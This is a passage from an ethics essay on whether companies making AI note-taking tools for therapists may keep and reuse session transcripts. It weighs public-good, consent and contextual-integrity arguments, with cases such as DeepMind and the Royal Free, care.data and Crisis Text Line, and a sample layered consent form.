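A different argument begins with the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a life. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian, 2016) generalises the example to the principle that people ought to help when doing so burdens them little and benefits someone else greatly. The same applies when many people each take on a small burden and together produce a large benefit, as they would if everyone could post a few millilitres of blood to end a shortage.

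They argue that research on health records is such a case. Patients don't have to do anything, so the main downside for them is the added risk of a privacy breach. They estimate from US government figures that breaches at healthcare providers affected about 0.02% of the population a year, compared with a 0.7% annual chance of being injured on the roads. They conclude that ethics committees should by default allow the research without consent, because the risk is minimal and the research can save lives.

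The 0.02% estimate doesn't suit documentation tools. Porsdam Mann and colleagues excluded breaches at business associates, reasoning that these data management companies don't carry out health research. But the maker of a documentation tool is a business associate, and it keeps the transcripts. Including all the breaches in their figures raises the rate about fifteenfold, to roughly 0.33% a year. The figures also stop in April 2016, long before the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a payments company, exposed the data of about 190 million people. A stolen transcript without names would usually do less harm than a stolen medical chart, so the risk to the nurse may still be small.

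The argument also depends on the records existing whether or not researchers use them, so that refusing consent does not protect anyone from having their records stolen. That holds for a hospital chart but not for a SimplePractice transcript, which the company keeps after the note is signed only for reuse.

Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, argues against the duty itself. He says Singer's principle is about preventing harm, whereas this version would oblige a passer-by to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing, if it cost little and pleased the child enough. He adds that much research prevents no harm, and that people can help others more reliably by giving blood or money. Ploug accepts a looser duty to help that lets each person choose how. His objection that research is uncertain to help seems weaker than the rest, since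 a collective practice can be worth joining even if most individual projects fail. But he is right that a general duty to help doesn't require the nurse to help in this particular way.

### Who goes missing when people can refuse

Defenders of reuse also argue that asking for consent makes the data worse. If people who refuse differ from those who agree, researchers who study only those who agree may reach conclusions that are wrong for those who refuse. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a review of 17 studies in which the two groups differed in age, sex, race, education, income and health, though in no consistent direction. A later review added 21 studies and found differences in mental health as well. Only about half of the patients in that review had consented. When Hamburg's cancer registry began to require consent, registrations fell by 70%, and research on the registry stopped.

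Megan Doerr, a genetic counsellor at the open-science organisation Sage Bionetworks, makes the same objection to opt-outs. She told Borfitz that opt-outs would make the data "even more biased than it already is" and that machine learning would amplify the bias. She favours notifying people and settling the matter through legislation, as a kind of consent by society.

Ploug replies that a difference between the groups does not by itself distort a result. A distortion matters only if it affects the question under study, remains after statistical correction and then influences treatment. Rothstein and Shoben, two critics whom Porsdam Mann and colleagues discuss, similarly think the bias is usually small. Others answer that its size cannot be known, because nobody observes the people who refused.

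For therapy, the worry is at least plausible. Clients who fear deportation, a custody dispute or a violent partner have good reasons to refuse, and a tool trained without sessions like theirs might write worse notes about them. But collecting transcripts by default would leave a bigger gap unfilled. A documentation company only has transcripts from clients whose therapists use its software, so people who can't afford therapy are missing whether or not anyone asks for consent. Therapists can also switch retention off for whole practices, so which clients are included also depends on their therapists' opinions.

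### Would a note-taking company qualify?

SimplePractice meets some of these conditions. It says it doesn't sell or share transcripts, and it earns money from software it builds, which Larson and colleagues allow. Better notes could also count as a public benefit, since Faden and colleagues include efforts to make care more efficient, and clients benefit when a tool stops inventing suicidal thoughts in their notes. Porsdam Mann and colleagues are stricter, requiring that any use of the records have significant value for public health or medicine.

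Other conditions are harder to meet. Larson's group waives consent where asking would be too burdensome, as it might be for a hospital with decades of old scans. Asking is easier in therapy, since a therapist typically sees her client every week or two and SimplePractice already supplies a consent form and a switch for each client. Larson also wants many developers to have access, so that no company can monopolize a public resource. SimplePractice doesn't share its transcripts. It could meet this condition by opening the pool to universities and competitors, but clients would probably like that even less, because a rule that makes sense for scans would give more strangers the text of their therapy sessions.

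No outside body decides whether a company's project is worth the risk, either. Faden's group would have institutions tell patients what they are studying and what they have learned, while SimplePractice leaves it to therapists to pass on its client guide. Talkspace published how it developed Smart Notes, which at least lets others learn from the work. But the ban on selling data does not stop a buyer from gaining control of records by acquiring the company that holds them, as Universal Health Services did when it bought Talkspace.

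A chatbot trained on therapy sessions might benefit the public more than a note-taking tool would, if it were safe, effective and cheap enough for people who cannot get a therapist. It would also be further from what the nurse expected when she started treatment.

### Five cases that lost trust

Hospitals, health services and a charity have tried to reuse records or conversations without getting each person's specific consent. In five well-known cases, patients, doctors or the press objected strongly.

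In late 2015 the Royal Free London, a group of public hospitals, began sending records of about 1.6 million identifiable patients to DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to alert clinicians to acute kidney injury. According to Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, the data included every blood test from the previous five years, hospital admissions and treatment for broken bones. The hospitals relied on implied consent, the idea that patients accept the sharing of information needed for their own care. Powles and Hodson objected that many patients had never had a kidney test and that some had left or died. The contract also let Google develop tools for other illnesses, although both parties publicly mentioned only kidneys. In a correction to their earlier account, Taylor and Wilson (2020) acknowledge in *Reasonable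 Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data* that the hospitals maintained their sole purpose was clinical safety testing.

The UK's Information Commissioner ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. The announcement, carried in Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017), lists the failure to inform patients adequately among the shortcomings. The regulator demanded changes but did not end the project, and according to Royal Free London, the regulator had no outstanding concerns by July 2019.

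A patient, Andrew Prismall, then sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the whole group, and the Court of Appeal rejected his claim in December 2024. *Misuse of private information* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024) explains that this kind of lawsuit fails unless the member with the weakest claim could win. For that member, the judge had imagined a patient who visited hospital once, for nothing sensitive, and might have posted about it on social media. The court accepted that patients can normally expect privacy for identifiable medical notes, and it did not hold that the sharing was proper. Therapy clients would find it easier to show that their records were sensitive, but their group claim could still fail because some people post about their therapy.

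England's care.data programme was meant to copy records from family doctors into a national database and link them with hospital data, for use by researchers and other approved organisations, including companies. A 2012 law gave the health service the power to collect the records, and patients could opt out. The government announced the programme in a leaflet, but a BBC poll cited by Porsdam Mann and colleagues found that less than a third of households had received it. The health service suspended the programme in 2014 and abandoned it in 2016. By then more than a million people had opted out of sharing their records, so the programme had helped to create gaps in data that was intended to be nearly complete.

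Researchers in London trained Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future health, on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. The data stayed inside a secure NHS system, and the researchers aimed to benefit the public. But family doctors had supplied their part of the data for research on COVID-19, and their professional bodies complained that nobody had consulted them about training an AI model. NHS England paused the project in 2025.

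The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google the records of adults it had treated from 2010 to 2016. The centre removed names but left in the dates of care and doctors' free-text notes. The parties treated the transfer as research, and their contract forbade Google to identify anyone. The university got a licence to use the resulting models. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify patients by matching the dates with location data from phones. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a federal appeals court ended the case in 2023 because he had not shown that the sharing injured him.

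The case closest to therapy involves Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people by text message. It gave anonymised conversations to Loris.ai, a customer service software company that it had helped to found and partly owned. For consent, the charity relied on the terms of service that texters accepted when they wrote in. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, and within days the charity stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete the data it had received.

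In each of these cases, people objected because an organisation had collected information for one purpose and used it for another, usually without making sure the people concerned knew. Their objections did not depend on proof that someone had misused a particular patient's secrets. Crisis Text Line is the easiest case to criticise on the public-good view, because better customer service does little for the next person in crisis. Foresight is a harder case for that view, because it met most of the conditions and doctors still objected.

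Porsdam Mann and colleagues blame the failure of care.data largely on poor communication, and better leaflets might have helped. But they also cite Carter and colleagues, who thought the programme seemed to break with the traditional role of family doctors and left people unsure whether it was a public good. *Giving something back*, a review of British and Irish attitudes, uses the term "social licence" for the public acceptance an organisation earns by behaving better than the law requires. A company that reuses therapy sessions would need that acceptance from people who confided in a therapist rather than in the company.

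### From blood tests to confidences

Unlike a blood test result, what a client says in therapy depends on who she thinks is listening. If the nurse learns that a company keeps her sessions, she may leave out the affair or the overdose, making both her therapy and the company's data worse. Ploug cites surveys in which 12–15% of patients had withheld information from clinicians because of privacy worries. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that about one in six patients do something to protect their privacy, such as avoiding care or giving false information. These surveys concern health records in general, so the effect could be larger in therapy, where talking is most of the treatment, or smaller if clients trust their therapists more than other clinicians.

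Larson's distinction between looking through data and looking at a patient is also harder to apply to therapy sessions. A radiologist can study a tumour without caring whose it is. If a patient's name is visible on a necklace in a scan, the recipient can report it and discard the data. In a therapy session, the identifying details are often the subject of the conversation. An engineer checking whether a note describes an overdose correctly has to read about the overdose. Someone studying how therapists respond to grief in thousands of sessions comes closer to looking through the data, though the data still has to include the particulars.

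The argument from reciprocity applies to patients because they benefit from a system to which others have contributed. Counting everyone as a potential patient would extend it to the brother and the supervisor, but the supervisor would then be obliged to contribute details of an affair that he never told any clinician about.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that a breach is more likely to do harm when it involves mental health, and that researchers should seek consent when the risk is more than minimal and asking is practicable. They think strict security might make the risk minimal again. But under their framework, a company that wanted to keep full transcripts without consent would have to show either that it had reduced the risk to that level or that it could not reasonably ask.

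### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer that refusing to reuse sessions also hurts people who are easy to overlook because they aren't in the room. According to US government surveys, roughly 60 million adults a year have a mental illness, and only about half of them get any treatment. If therapy records could help train therapists, expose bad care or build tools for people on waiting lists, then a rule that protects current clients harms everyone still waiting. Leaving therapy out of the learning health system could also make mental health care improve more slowly than the rest of medicine.

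This is the best argument for the view, but it supports some kinds of reuse much more than others. It depends on whether real sessions improve such tools and whether the people who lack care would get the tools. Software that saves a therapist an hour of paperwork helps someone on a waiting list only if the therapist uses that hour to see another client.

The reply is also stronger if someone other than the company decides. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a public authority that would judge each riskier project, with public funds compensating anyone harmed by a breach. *Lung cancer screening with AI can discover cures for many early diseases* suggests a public utility that would govern access to scans while clinics kept storing them. A data trust would go further and give trustees a legal duty to manage the data in the interests of the people it describes. There is also a technical way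 to restrict access. When Sage Bionetworks had mammograms it could not de-identify, it ran developers' models on the images itself, so the developers never saw them. A trust could do this with therapy transcripts, although a model may retain some of its training data.

Such bodies are slow and expensive. Doerr told Borfitz that vetting researchers for All of Us, a US government health database, was a job for 25 people and would take two to three years to set up. But a trust with former clients on its board could refuse a project like Loris.ai, which the people texting Crisis Text Line had no practical way to do.

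Ploug doubts that any committee can replace the patient's decision, because people weigh the same risks differently and a committee doesn't know how each would choose. A board could estimate how likely a reader would be to recognise the bakery fire, but it could not know whether the nurse would gladly give her brother's story to help another family or would rather that nobody kept it.

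## The view that each client must agree first

Asking the nurse is the obvious way to find out whether she would share her brother's story to help another family. Several professional bodies and many therapists and clients think somebody must ask her before a company reuses her session, even if software has removed her name and the reuse would help other patients. She told her therapist about the overdose to get help with it. On this view, only she can decide whether her words should be used for anything else, and a company that decides for her wrongs her even if nobody recognises her in the transcript.

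### What counts as agreement

Consent is valid only if the person has the relevant information and understands it. She must have capacity, meaning she can weigh the information and reach a decision. She must also choose freely, and be able to refuse or change her mind without losing her care. The nurse could sign a consent form without meeting several of these conditions.

A client needs to know that the software writes down everything she says and that the company may keep the text after her therapist signs the note. She also needs to know who might read it and why the company wants it. Her therapist may not know all this. Clinicians at Kaiser Permanente told reporters from American Community Media, in a story published by The Markup, that they don't tell clients where recordings go, how long they stay there or who has access when asking for consent, partly because Kaiser hadn't given clinicians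 that information. Kaiser replied that it records nobody without their knowledge and consent, but this doesn't address whether clients are told what happens to the recordings.

The nurse may also take "de-identified" to mean "unrecognisable", so a careful therapist might ask her to explain in her own words which details of the bakery fire would remain. In a sample script from Physicians Practice (2026), the doctor tells the patient that the AI "only records medical details we discuss". A therapist who said this about Note Taker would be misinforming the nurse, because Note Taker transcribes the whole session.

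Distress doesn't usually remove a person's capacity to decide, and the nurse almost certainly has that capacity. But clients often sign forms at the first appointment, when they may be most distressed. The nurse would be agreeing to the reuse of a conversation she hasn't had, so she couldn't take her supervisor's affair into account if she didn't expect to mention it.

Whether she can choose freely depends on what happens if she refuses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) advises therapists to make a reasonable effort to treat a client who refuses an AI tool without it. If that is impossible, the therapist should try to connect the client with someone who can. Such a referral may be a fair alternative in a city, but the nurse's small town may have no other therapist.

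### Molly Quinn's session

A client who speaks up may still be recorded. Molly Quinn, the 31-year-old Arkansas librarian who said she felt violated, had seen her therapist for two years. According to the NPR story, which Michigan Public also carried, the therapist mentioned trying an AI tool for notes, and Quinn asked to research it first. She wanted to know whether her words would stay local or go to the cloud. Halfway through the same session, she noticed that the therapist wasn't taking notes as usual and had propped up an iPad, and she realised it was recording. She froze briefly, then kept talking.

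Afterwards she felt sick about it and cancelled her next appointment. The therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn no longer trusted her. By January she had found another therapist, whom she told from the start not to use AI.

Quinn had asked for time, which meant no for the moment. Someone watching the second half of that session might still have thought she consented, because she knew about the recording and carried on, but to object again she would have had to confront the person she was confiding in. NPR gives only Quinn's account. A client whose company keeps transcripts by default has even less chance to object, because there is no iPad for her to notice.

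### One signature for four agreements

A client who signs a single form may be agreeing to four things: that her therapist can record her, and that the company can keep the transcript, use it to improve the note-writing tool, and use it to build a chatbot.

Recording helps the nurse's own care the most. Kym Tolson, a therapist who also consults for Berries, told NPR that she now spends about two minutes per client on notes instead of 15 to 20. The nurse might gladly accept a tool that lets her therapist look at her instead of a notepad. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy similarly finds it easier to justify trainees recording sessions for their supervisors because the client is likely to benefit. That argument gets weaker with each further agreement. Better software may help the nurse a little in later sessions, but a chatbot mainly helps other people and the company that sells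 it.

A client could sensibly agree to recording but refuse everything else. A company that treats her consent to recording as covering the rest has no evidence that she wants the rest.

According to *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers*, Talkspace asked clients for separate consent to drafting notes, which most patients seem to accept. But it relied on its privacy policy to cover product development, which worries patients more.

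### What people choose when they know more

The best evidence on this comes from general medicine. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied a trial of AI documentation tools at NYU Langone, a New York health system. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians and surveyed 103 patients who had already experienced such a tool, paying each patient $30 for an hour-long online questionnaire.

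When patients had only basic information about the technology, 84 (82%) consented. When they also learned about the AI's features, how their data would be stored and the involvement of companies, 57 (55%) did, almost a third fewer.

The researchers did not randomly assign patients to a short or a long description, and they say their design cannot establish causes. The longer text may have put some people off because it was long, or because it made them think there was something to worry about. The sample was also small, English-speaking and highly educated, and none of the clinicians was a psychotherapist. Still, the drop is large, and it fits the patients' other answers. Three-quarters felt comfortable with their doctor using the tool, but 59% did not want the company that made it to have their data. About a third said they would be more likely to censor themselves when discussing mental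 health.

Patients in real clinics seem far more willing. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente covering more than 2.5 million uses, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after seeing a sign or hearing an explanation. People may worry less in practice than in surveys, or they may find it harder to refuse when the doctor is waiting to start. The Kaiser figure fits both explanations, so a company should be cautious about citing it as proof that patients approve.

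*Exploring the Views of Young People*, a British survey that included people with a history of self-harm, comes closer to the question of reuse. Of about 1,765 respondents, 77% strongly agreed that they should have a right to opt out of sharing mental health data, yet 68% strongly agreed that such data should help researchers understand mental illness. Most evidently saw no conflict between supporting the research and wanting a choice. About 11% strongly agreed that they would be less likely to use National Health Service mental health care if they knew researchers would receive their data. The survey covered sharing routine records with researchers, not transcripts with companies, so it may understate how strongly therapy clients would object to commercial training.

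### The therapist's influence

An opt-in system lets a company reuse a person's data only after she agrees, while an opt-out system lets it do so unless she objects. Defaults matter because many people never change them. An opt-out can still respect a person's choice if she knows about it and can easily use it. But SimplePractice's default is in the therapist's account, so a therapist who leaves it alone has in effect decided for every client. The nurse may never have been told there was anything to object to, so her silence can't count as even weak agreement.

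Asking the nurse in the therapy room instead creates another difficulty, because she may not want to disappoint her therapist. One physician asked Lawrence and colleagues, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, a survey of 54 patients, 19 said they would be more likely to consent if their clinician recommended the tool, 29 said it would make no difference, and six said they would be less likely to consent. The effect could be stronger in therapy, where the relationship is a large part of the treatment, but the survey did not test that.

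The wording of the request can add to the pressure. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the Kaiser social worker in The Markup's story, told American Community Media that patients often hear that the tool reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families. A patient who declines may then feel she is making her doctor's life harder. When Ligia Pacheco, another Kaiser social worker, was a patient herself, her doctor didn't ask for consent but told her the tool would be on. She refused, and the doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable. Pacheco later changed doctors. Therapists can feel pressure too. Marcucci-Morris said managers often recommend the tool to clinicians who face discipline over late notes.

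The four agreements differ in what the therapist gains from them. She saves time when a client accepts recording, but usually gains nothing when a company keeps the transcript, so she doesn't need to ask about retention in person or even learn the answer. The company could ask the nurse through an online portal. One patient in the NYU study suggested leaving the request to the front desk for the same reason, although in a small town the nurse might know the receptionist.

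### Couples, groups and children

In couples therapy, two people create one transcript. If only one of them agrees to its reuse, the company can't simply delete the other's half, because each partner also talks about the other. Talkspace had not extended Smart Notes to couples therapy by the time of its study. A sensible rule would let either partner veto reuse and would count one partner's later withdrawal for both, even if they have separated.

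In a group, the same rule makes reuse impractical. Suppose eight members decide independently and each has an 82% chance of agreeing, which is the share who consented after the brief description at NYU. All eight would agree only about 20% of the time. At 55%, the share who consented after the detailed description, all eight would agree less than 1% of the time. Real members don't decide independently, and the last person to hold out would feel pressure from the other seven. Asking each member privately and announcing only the overall result would protect that person.

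A parent or guardian usually has to give permission for a child, though many US states let teenagers consent to some counselling themselves. The therapist should also explain the proposed use to the child and seek her agreement. But a parent who signs for a 15-year-old doesn't know what is in the transcript, which may include the teenager's complaints about that parent. The teenager may also feel differently about its use at 18, and if the company has removed the link between client and transcript, it can't find hers. The safest course would be not to reuse children's sessions on a parent's signature alone.

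No one asks the nurse's brother or supervisor for consent. To ask the brother, somebody would have to tell him that his sister is in therapy and has talked about his overdose, which would breach her confidentiality to protect his privacy. Clients have always told therapists about people who didn't agree to be discussed, and few people object, because clients need to talk about their lives. That need justifies discussing other people in therapy, but not using those discussions to build a company's product. The nurse can consent to the use of her own story, but it is doubtful that she can consent to the use of her brother's.

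People who insist on consent could reply that someone may write a memoir without her relatives' permission. But a memoirist chooses what to publish and takes responsibility for it, whereas the nurse was speaking in confidence. At a minimum, the company should remove detailed stories about other people, which will often leave it little to train on.

### What professional bodies ask of therapists

The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA), whose latest amendments took effect in 2017, requires psychologists to get permission from everyone whose voice or image they record. They must also discuss the foreseeable uses of the information their work generates, normally at the outset. The code was not written with AI in mind, but a psychologist who knows that her software provider keeps transcripts can foresee their reuse, so she should arguably mention it.

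However, companies could cite the same code in their defence. It lets psychologists discuss a case in teaching or writing without the client's consent if they take reasonable steps to disguise her, and a company could say that it does the same when it de-identifies a transcript. The comparison is imperfect, since the psychologist knows the client and can judge what her neighbours would recognise, whereas SimplePractice's software processes transcripts from thousands of strangers. Still, the exception means that the profession has never required consent for every use of a client's story.

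The APA is rewriting its ethics code. The draft it released for comment would treat consent as a continuing process. Psychologists would have to update consent when circumstances change, which would plausibly include a company's decision to start keeping transcripts. In August 2025 the Ethics Code Task Force (2025) was working through more than 2,650 comments on the draft. For now, the American Psychological Association's *Companion Checklist* (2026) suggests that psychologists check whether a tool comes with a sample consent form or requires them to attest that they have obtained consent. Such an attestation gives the company some legal protection, but it can't show that the client understood.

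Other groups have been more explicit. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026), written for a society within the APA, says that clients are entitled to meaningful disclosure and a genuine opportunity to decline, though this guidance is not APA policy. *Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Psychology* (Clinton, Elgier and colleagues, 2026) goes further, saying that consent must include an opt-in for the use of individual data, without deceptive design. These principles were written for the Global Psychology Alliance, a network of psychologists' organisations, and do not override national codes. A company could also argue that a de-identified transcript is no longer "individual data".

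The Australian Psychological Society (APS) is the strictest of these bodies. According to the APS's *Using AI in psychological practice*, its guidelines require written consent for each tool, because a general agreement to "AI" could cover anything from a note-taker to a digital therapeutic assistant. Psychologists should also prevent client data from being used for training. Gemma Sharp, the professor who led the work, says that clients are "almost too willing" to agree, so psychologists need to slow down and explain where the data goes. She also advises them to raise consent again later, since a client may feel differently after a week.

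These rules and recommendations apply to psychologists, and a software company can ignore them without risking a licence. The therapist therefore has the duty to ask for the client's consent, while the company controls the transcript and writes the terms.

### Broad, specific and dynamic consent

With broad consent, the nurse agrees once to a described range of future uses, such as research on mental health, usually on the understanding that someone will review each project. With specific consent, she agrees to one project at a time. Dynamic consent gives her an online account where she can see new proposals as they arise and change her answers.

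People disagree about how they want to consent to data sharing. *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public* reports on 1,510 people, nearly all of them participants in two long-running British studies. Of these, 39% preferred to consent once at the start, 42% wanted a chance to refuse every time, and only 5% said there was no need to ask. These volunteers had already trusted researchers for years, so therapy clients might well be more cautious. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, heart patients in focus groups were similarly divided, but they cared more about consent when outside parties might receive their data than when their own care team used it.

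Broad consent could be reasonable for fixing errors in notes, where the purpose is narrow and the nurse can picture what the company will do. It is a poor fit for chatbots, because "product development" might mean a better spell checker or a replacement for her therapist. Talkspace's privacy policy is similar in scope to broad consent, but a client who accepts it does not get a new choice about each product.

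Dynamic consent, which seems the best option in theory, would require the company to keep some link between the nurse and her transcript so that it could act on her answers. SimplePractice cuts that link to protect her from its own employees. A separate organisation could hold the link, but this would cost more and still carry some risk of a breach.

### When she changes her mind

A client can normally withdraw consent to recording at any time, and the therapist can turn off the software. Undoing the company's earlier use of her session is harder, even if it can still find the transcript. If engineers have read the transcript and rewritten a prompt, deleting the transcript will not reverse the change. If the company has fine-tuned a model on the session, its influence is spread across parameters that thousands of other sessions also changed, so deleting the file does not change the model.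 The most dependable remedy is to retrain the model without her session, which may be too expensive to do for one person.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells therapists that when a client withdraws consent, they should promptly stop using the tool and warn her that the provider may still store and use the data it already has, as the therapist's contract allows. The client needs to hear this before she agrees. Otherwise she may say yes because she thinks she can take it back.

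### What a better form would look like

Lawrence and colleagues recommend an opt-in in two steps, with information before the visit and a confirmation just before the appointment. They would keep this consent separate from general treatment forms and might let patients accept the tool for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. A layered form extends that idea to reuse. It starts with a short question for each agreement and provides more detail for anyone who wants it. For the nurse, an invented version might look like this:

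| Question | What she learns before answering | How long she can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| May software record and transcribe my sessions to draft notes? | It writes down everything we both say. My therapist checks the draft. | At any time, even during a session |
| May the company keep my transcripts after my therapist signs the notes? | Software removes names and dates, but someone who knows me might recognise my story. | For 60 days, after which the company can't find my transcript |
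| May the company use them to correct and improve its note-writing tool? | Employees may read them. The company won't fine-tune a model on them. | For the same 60 days, during which nobody uses them |
| May the company use them to build a chatbot for other people? | The company may profit, and the chatbot may retain some of what I said. | Until training starts, on a date the company gives me |

The default answer to every question is no, and the client's therapist sees only her answer to the first. Because of the last question, the company must keep a protected link to her transcript until training begins, even after 60 days, so she should see that exception before she agrees.

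Suppose she agrees to recording, retention and improvements to the tool, but refuses to let her sessions be used for the chatbot. Three weeks later she talks about her supervisor's affair. That evening she excludes the session through the portal, and the company deletes the transcript before anyone reads it. Her therapist doesn't have to spend part of the next session discussing data policy. She still can't consent for her brother, so the company would also need to remove his story or leave out the sessions that depend on it.

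### Does asking achieve anything?

A fair criticism of requiring consent is that people don't read forms. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU and one of Lawrence's co-authors, told NPR that people scroll through them or feel pressured to agree, and that a form alone does not show that a choice was informed. She concludes that therapists should also talk to clients about recording. It would be odd to conclude that companies needn't ask, since a client who doesn't read the form is left out if the default is no.

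Too many questions can also wear people down. A client asked four questions at each of 50 sessions a year would answer 200, and would soon stop thinking about them. A clinician in the NYU study complained that explaining consent wastes time when every second of a visit counts, and another found that the request made some patients suspicious. The layered form limits this burden by asking once and letting the client exclude particular sessions. A yearly reminder and a new question whenever the purpose changes would probably be enough.

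Surveys may also exaggerate how much people care. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, used a language model to classify 6,514 posts about such concerns from medical communities on Reddit. About 32% dealt with human oversight and 30% with safety, while fewer than 1% were mainly about sharing data with third parties. In the NYU survey, by contrast, nearly every patient called it important to know who could access the recordings. People may rate almost anything as important when a researcher asks. But the Reddit figures may understate concern, because people can't complain online about a practice they have never heard of, and many of the posts came from communities where clinicians discuss their work.

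The objection about future uses is harder to answer. A company can't describe a product that nobody has thought of yet, and Universal Health Services' purchase of Talkspace shows that the company may have a new owner by then. Defenders of reuse, who already think consent too burdensome for old records, would let a committee decide. Someone who puts the client's agreement first has to say that the company must ask her again before any unforeseen use, and that it can't use the transcript if it can't reach her. The company would then have to keep a way of contacting the nurse for as long as it keeps the transcript, or use it only for what she agreed to at the start.

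## The contextual integrity view, that information must follow the norms of therapy

Even if the nurse reads the layered form, understands it and agrees to everything, Helen Nissenbaum would still ask whether a software company should receive what people say in therapy. Someone who cares only about consent would have no objection left, except on behalf of the nurse's brother. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the answer depends on the norms of therapy, which neither the nurse nor her therapist created.

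### The five parts of a norm

Nissenbaum developed the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public. Cameras and shopper cards record things people do in front of others, so anyone who equates privacy with secrecy will struggle to say why this surveillance matters. Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that every setting, even a public street, has its own norms about information. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of life have different standards of justice.

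The article describes norms of appropriateness, which cover what is appropriate to reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution, which cover where that information may go. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a patient in a medical setting, who may appropriately share details of his physical condition but not his salary. A therapy client might well discuss her salary if worry about money keeps her awake, so the norms can differ within the same clinic.

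Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2009) gives a more exact account, in which every norm has five parameters. According to excerpts published by Internet2, a US university technology consortium, three of these are people in particular roles, namely the sender, the recipient and the subject, whom the information is about. The fourth is the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a family story. The fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which information passes from one party to another. Confidentiality and consent are two such conditions. Others are that the recipient needs the information, that the law compels someone to reveal it, or that somebody has paid for it.

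One norm of therapy is that a client (the sender) tells her therapist (the recipient) about herself and the people in her life (the subjects), including things she has told nobody else (the information type), in confidence and for her treatment (the transmission principle). Purpose is not a separate parameter. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) includes it in the transmission principle, as when a patient gives a doctor medical data for a check-up, and this section does the same for convenience.

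Contextual integrity identifies actors by their roles. If the therapist also sat on the board of the nurse's hospital, she could not use as a board member what she had heard in therapy about the supervisor's affair.

Settings also have purposes, which Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, considers their most important feature. Health care's aims include relieving pain and curing disease, though people disagree about which aims come first. For Nissenbaum, privacy means that information flows appropriately, not that it stops moving, so the nurse loses no privacy by telling her therapist about the overdose.

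### Testing a new practice

In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum gives a nine-step procedure for judging a new practice, which has two main stages. The first is to describe how information moves under the practice and compare the actors, the information type and the transmission principle with existing norms. A change in any of these is a prima facie violation and creates a presumption against the practice. In the second stage, the practice's defenders can try to overcome that presumption.

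In the second stage, the analyst looks for harms and for effects on freedom, fairness and the balance of power, then asks whether the new practice serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu divide this stage into three levels: who gains and who loses, the effects on values such as justice and democracy, and the effects on the aims of the setting.

Nissenbaum's example is the rule that doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials. The rule departs from strict confidentiality, but she finds it acceptable because it supports the values of health care. She explicitly does not justify it as a trade-off between the patient's interests and other people's. This separates her from the defenders of easy rescue, who would weigh the nurse's small burden against a stranger's large benefit, though not completely, since the rule still benefits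 other people by protecting them from infection. But her approach excludes benefits unrelated to health, such as the better customer service that Loris.ai hoped to get from Crisis Text Line's conversations.

### Five flows of the nurse's words

The table shows five flows of what the nurse said about her brother, the bakery and her supervisor. The last two assume that a company keeps transcripts to train a model and then uses the model in a chatbot.

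| Flow | Sender and recipient | Subject and information type | Transmission principle | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To her therapist | The nurse to her therapist | The nurse, her brother and her supervisor; whatever she chooses to say | In confidence, for her treatment | Starting point |
| To a clinical supervisor | Her therapist to a senior clinician | The same people, usually unnamed; the parts the therapist wants help with | In confidence, to improve the nurse's care and the therapist's skill | Sender, recipient, information type and, slightly, transmission principle |
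| To a documentation tool | Her therapist to a software company and its suppliers | The same people, named; everything both speakers say | Under contract, to draft a note | Recipient, information type, transmission principle |
| To a retained training set | The company to its engineers and any later owner | The same people, without the listed identifiers; the whole conversation | By default or with consent, to develop products | Sender, recipient, information type, transmission principle |
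| To a chatbot's users | The chatbot's maker to strangers | Perhaps nobody recognisable; ways of talking learned from many sessions, possibly with fragments of hers | On the company's terms of service | All five |

Supervision changes several parameters of the information flow and is still unobjectionable, so the number of changes doesn't measure how bad a flow is. Supervision is itself a norm of therapy. Therapists have consulted supervisors for generations, the supervisor also owes the nurse confidentiality, and the conversation is partly for her benefit.

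The documentation tool has no such history. Its maker is not a clinician and receives every word instead of the therapist's selection. These differences are enough for a presumption against the tool, but the company has a fair answer. The tool writes the nurse's own therapy note and frees her therapist to look at her, and the contract limits what the company may do with her identifiable words. If the company deletes the transcript once the therapist signs the note, the arrangement is much like paying a discreet typist. The answer would be weaker if clients became guarded, as some patients in the NYU survey said they might.

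When the transcript goes into the training set, the company is the sender, and the therapist, who promised confidentiality, no longer has any part in the flow. Nissenbaum argues in her book that information shared with anyone is not then "up for grabs", because a norm covers particular recipients acting in particular roles. The company received the transcript as the therapist's note-writer, so it takes on a different role when it keeps the transcript to develop a product, even if doing so exposes the nurse to nobody new.

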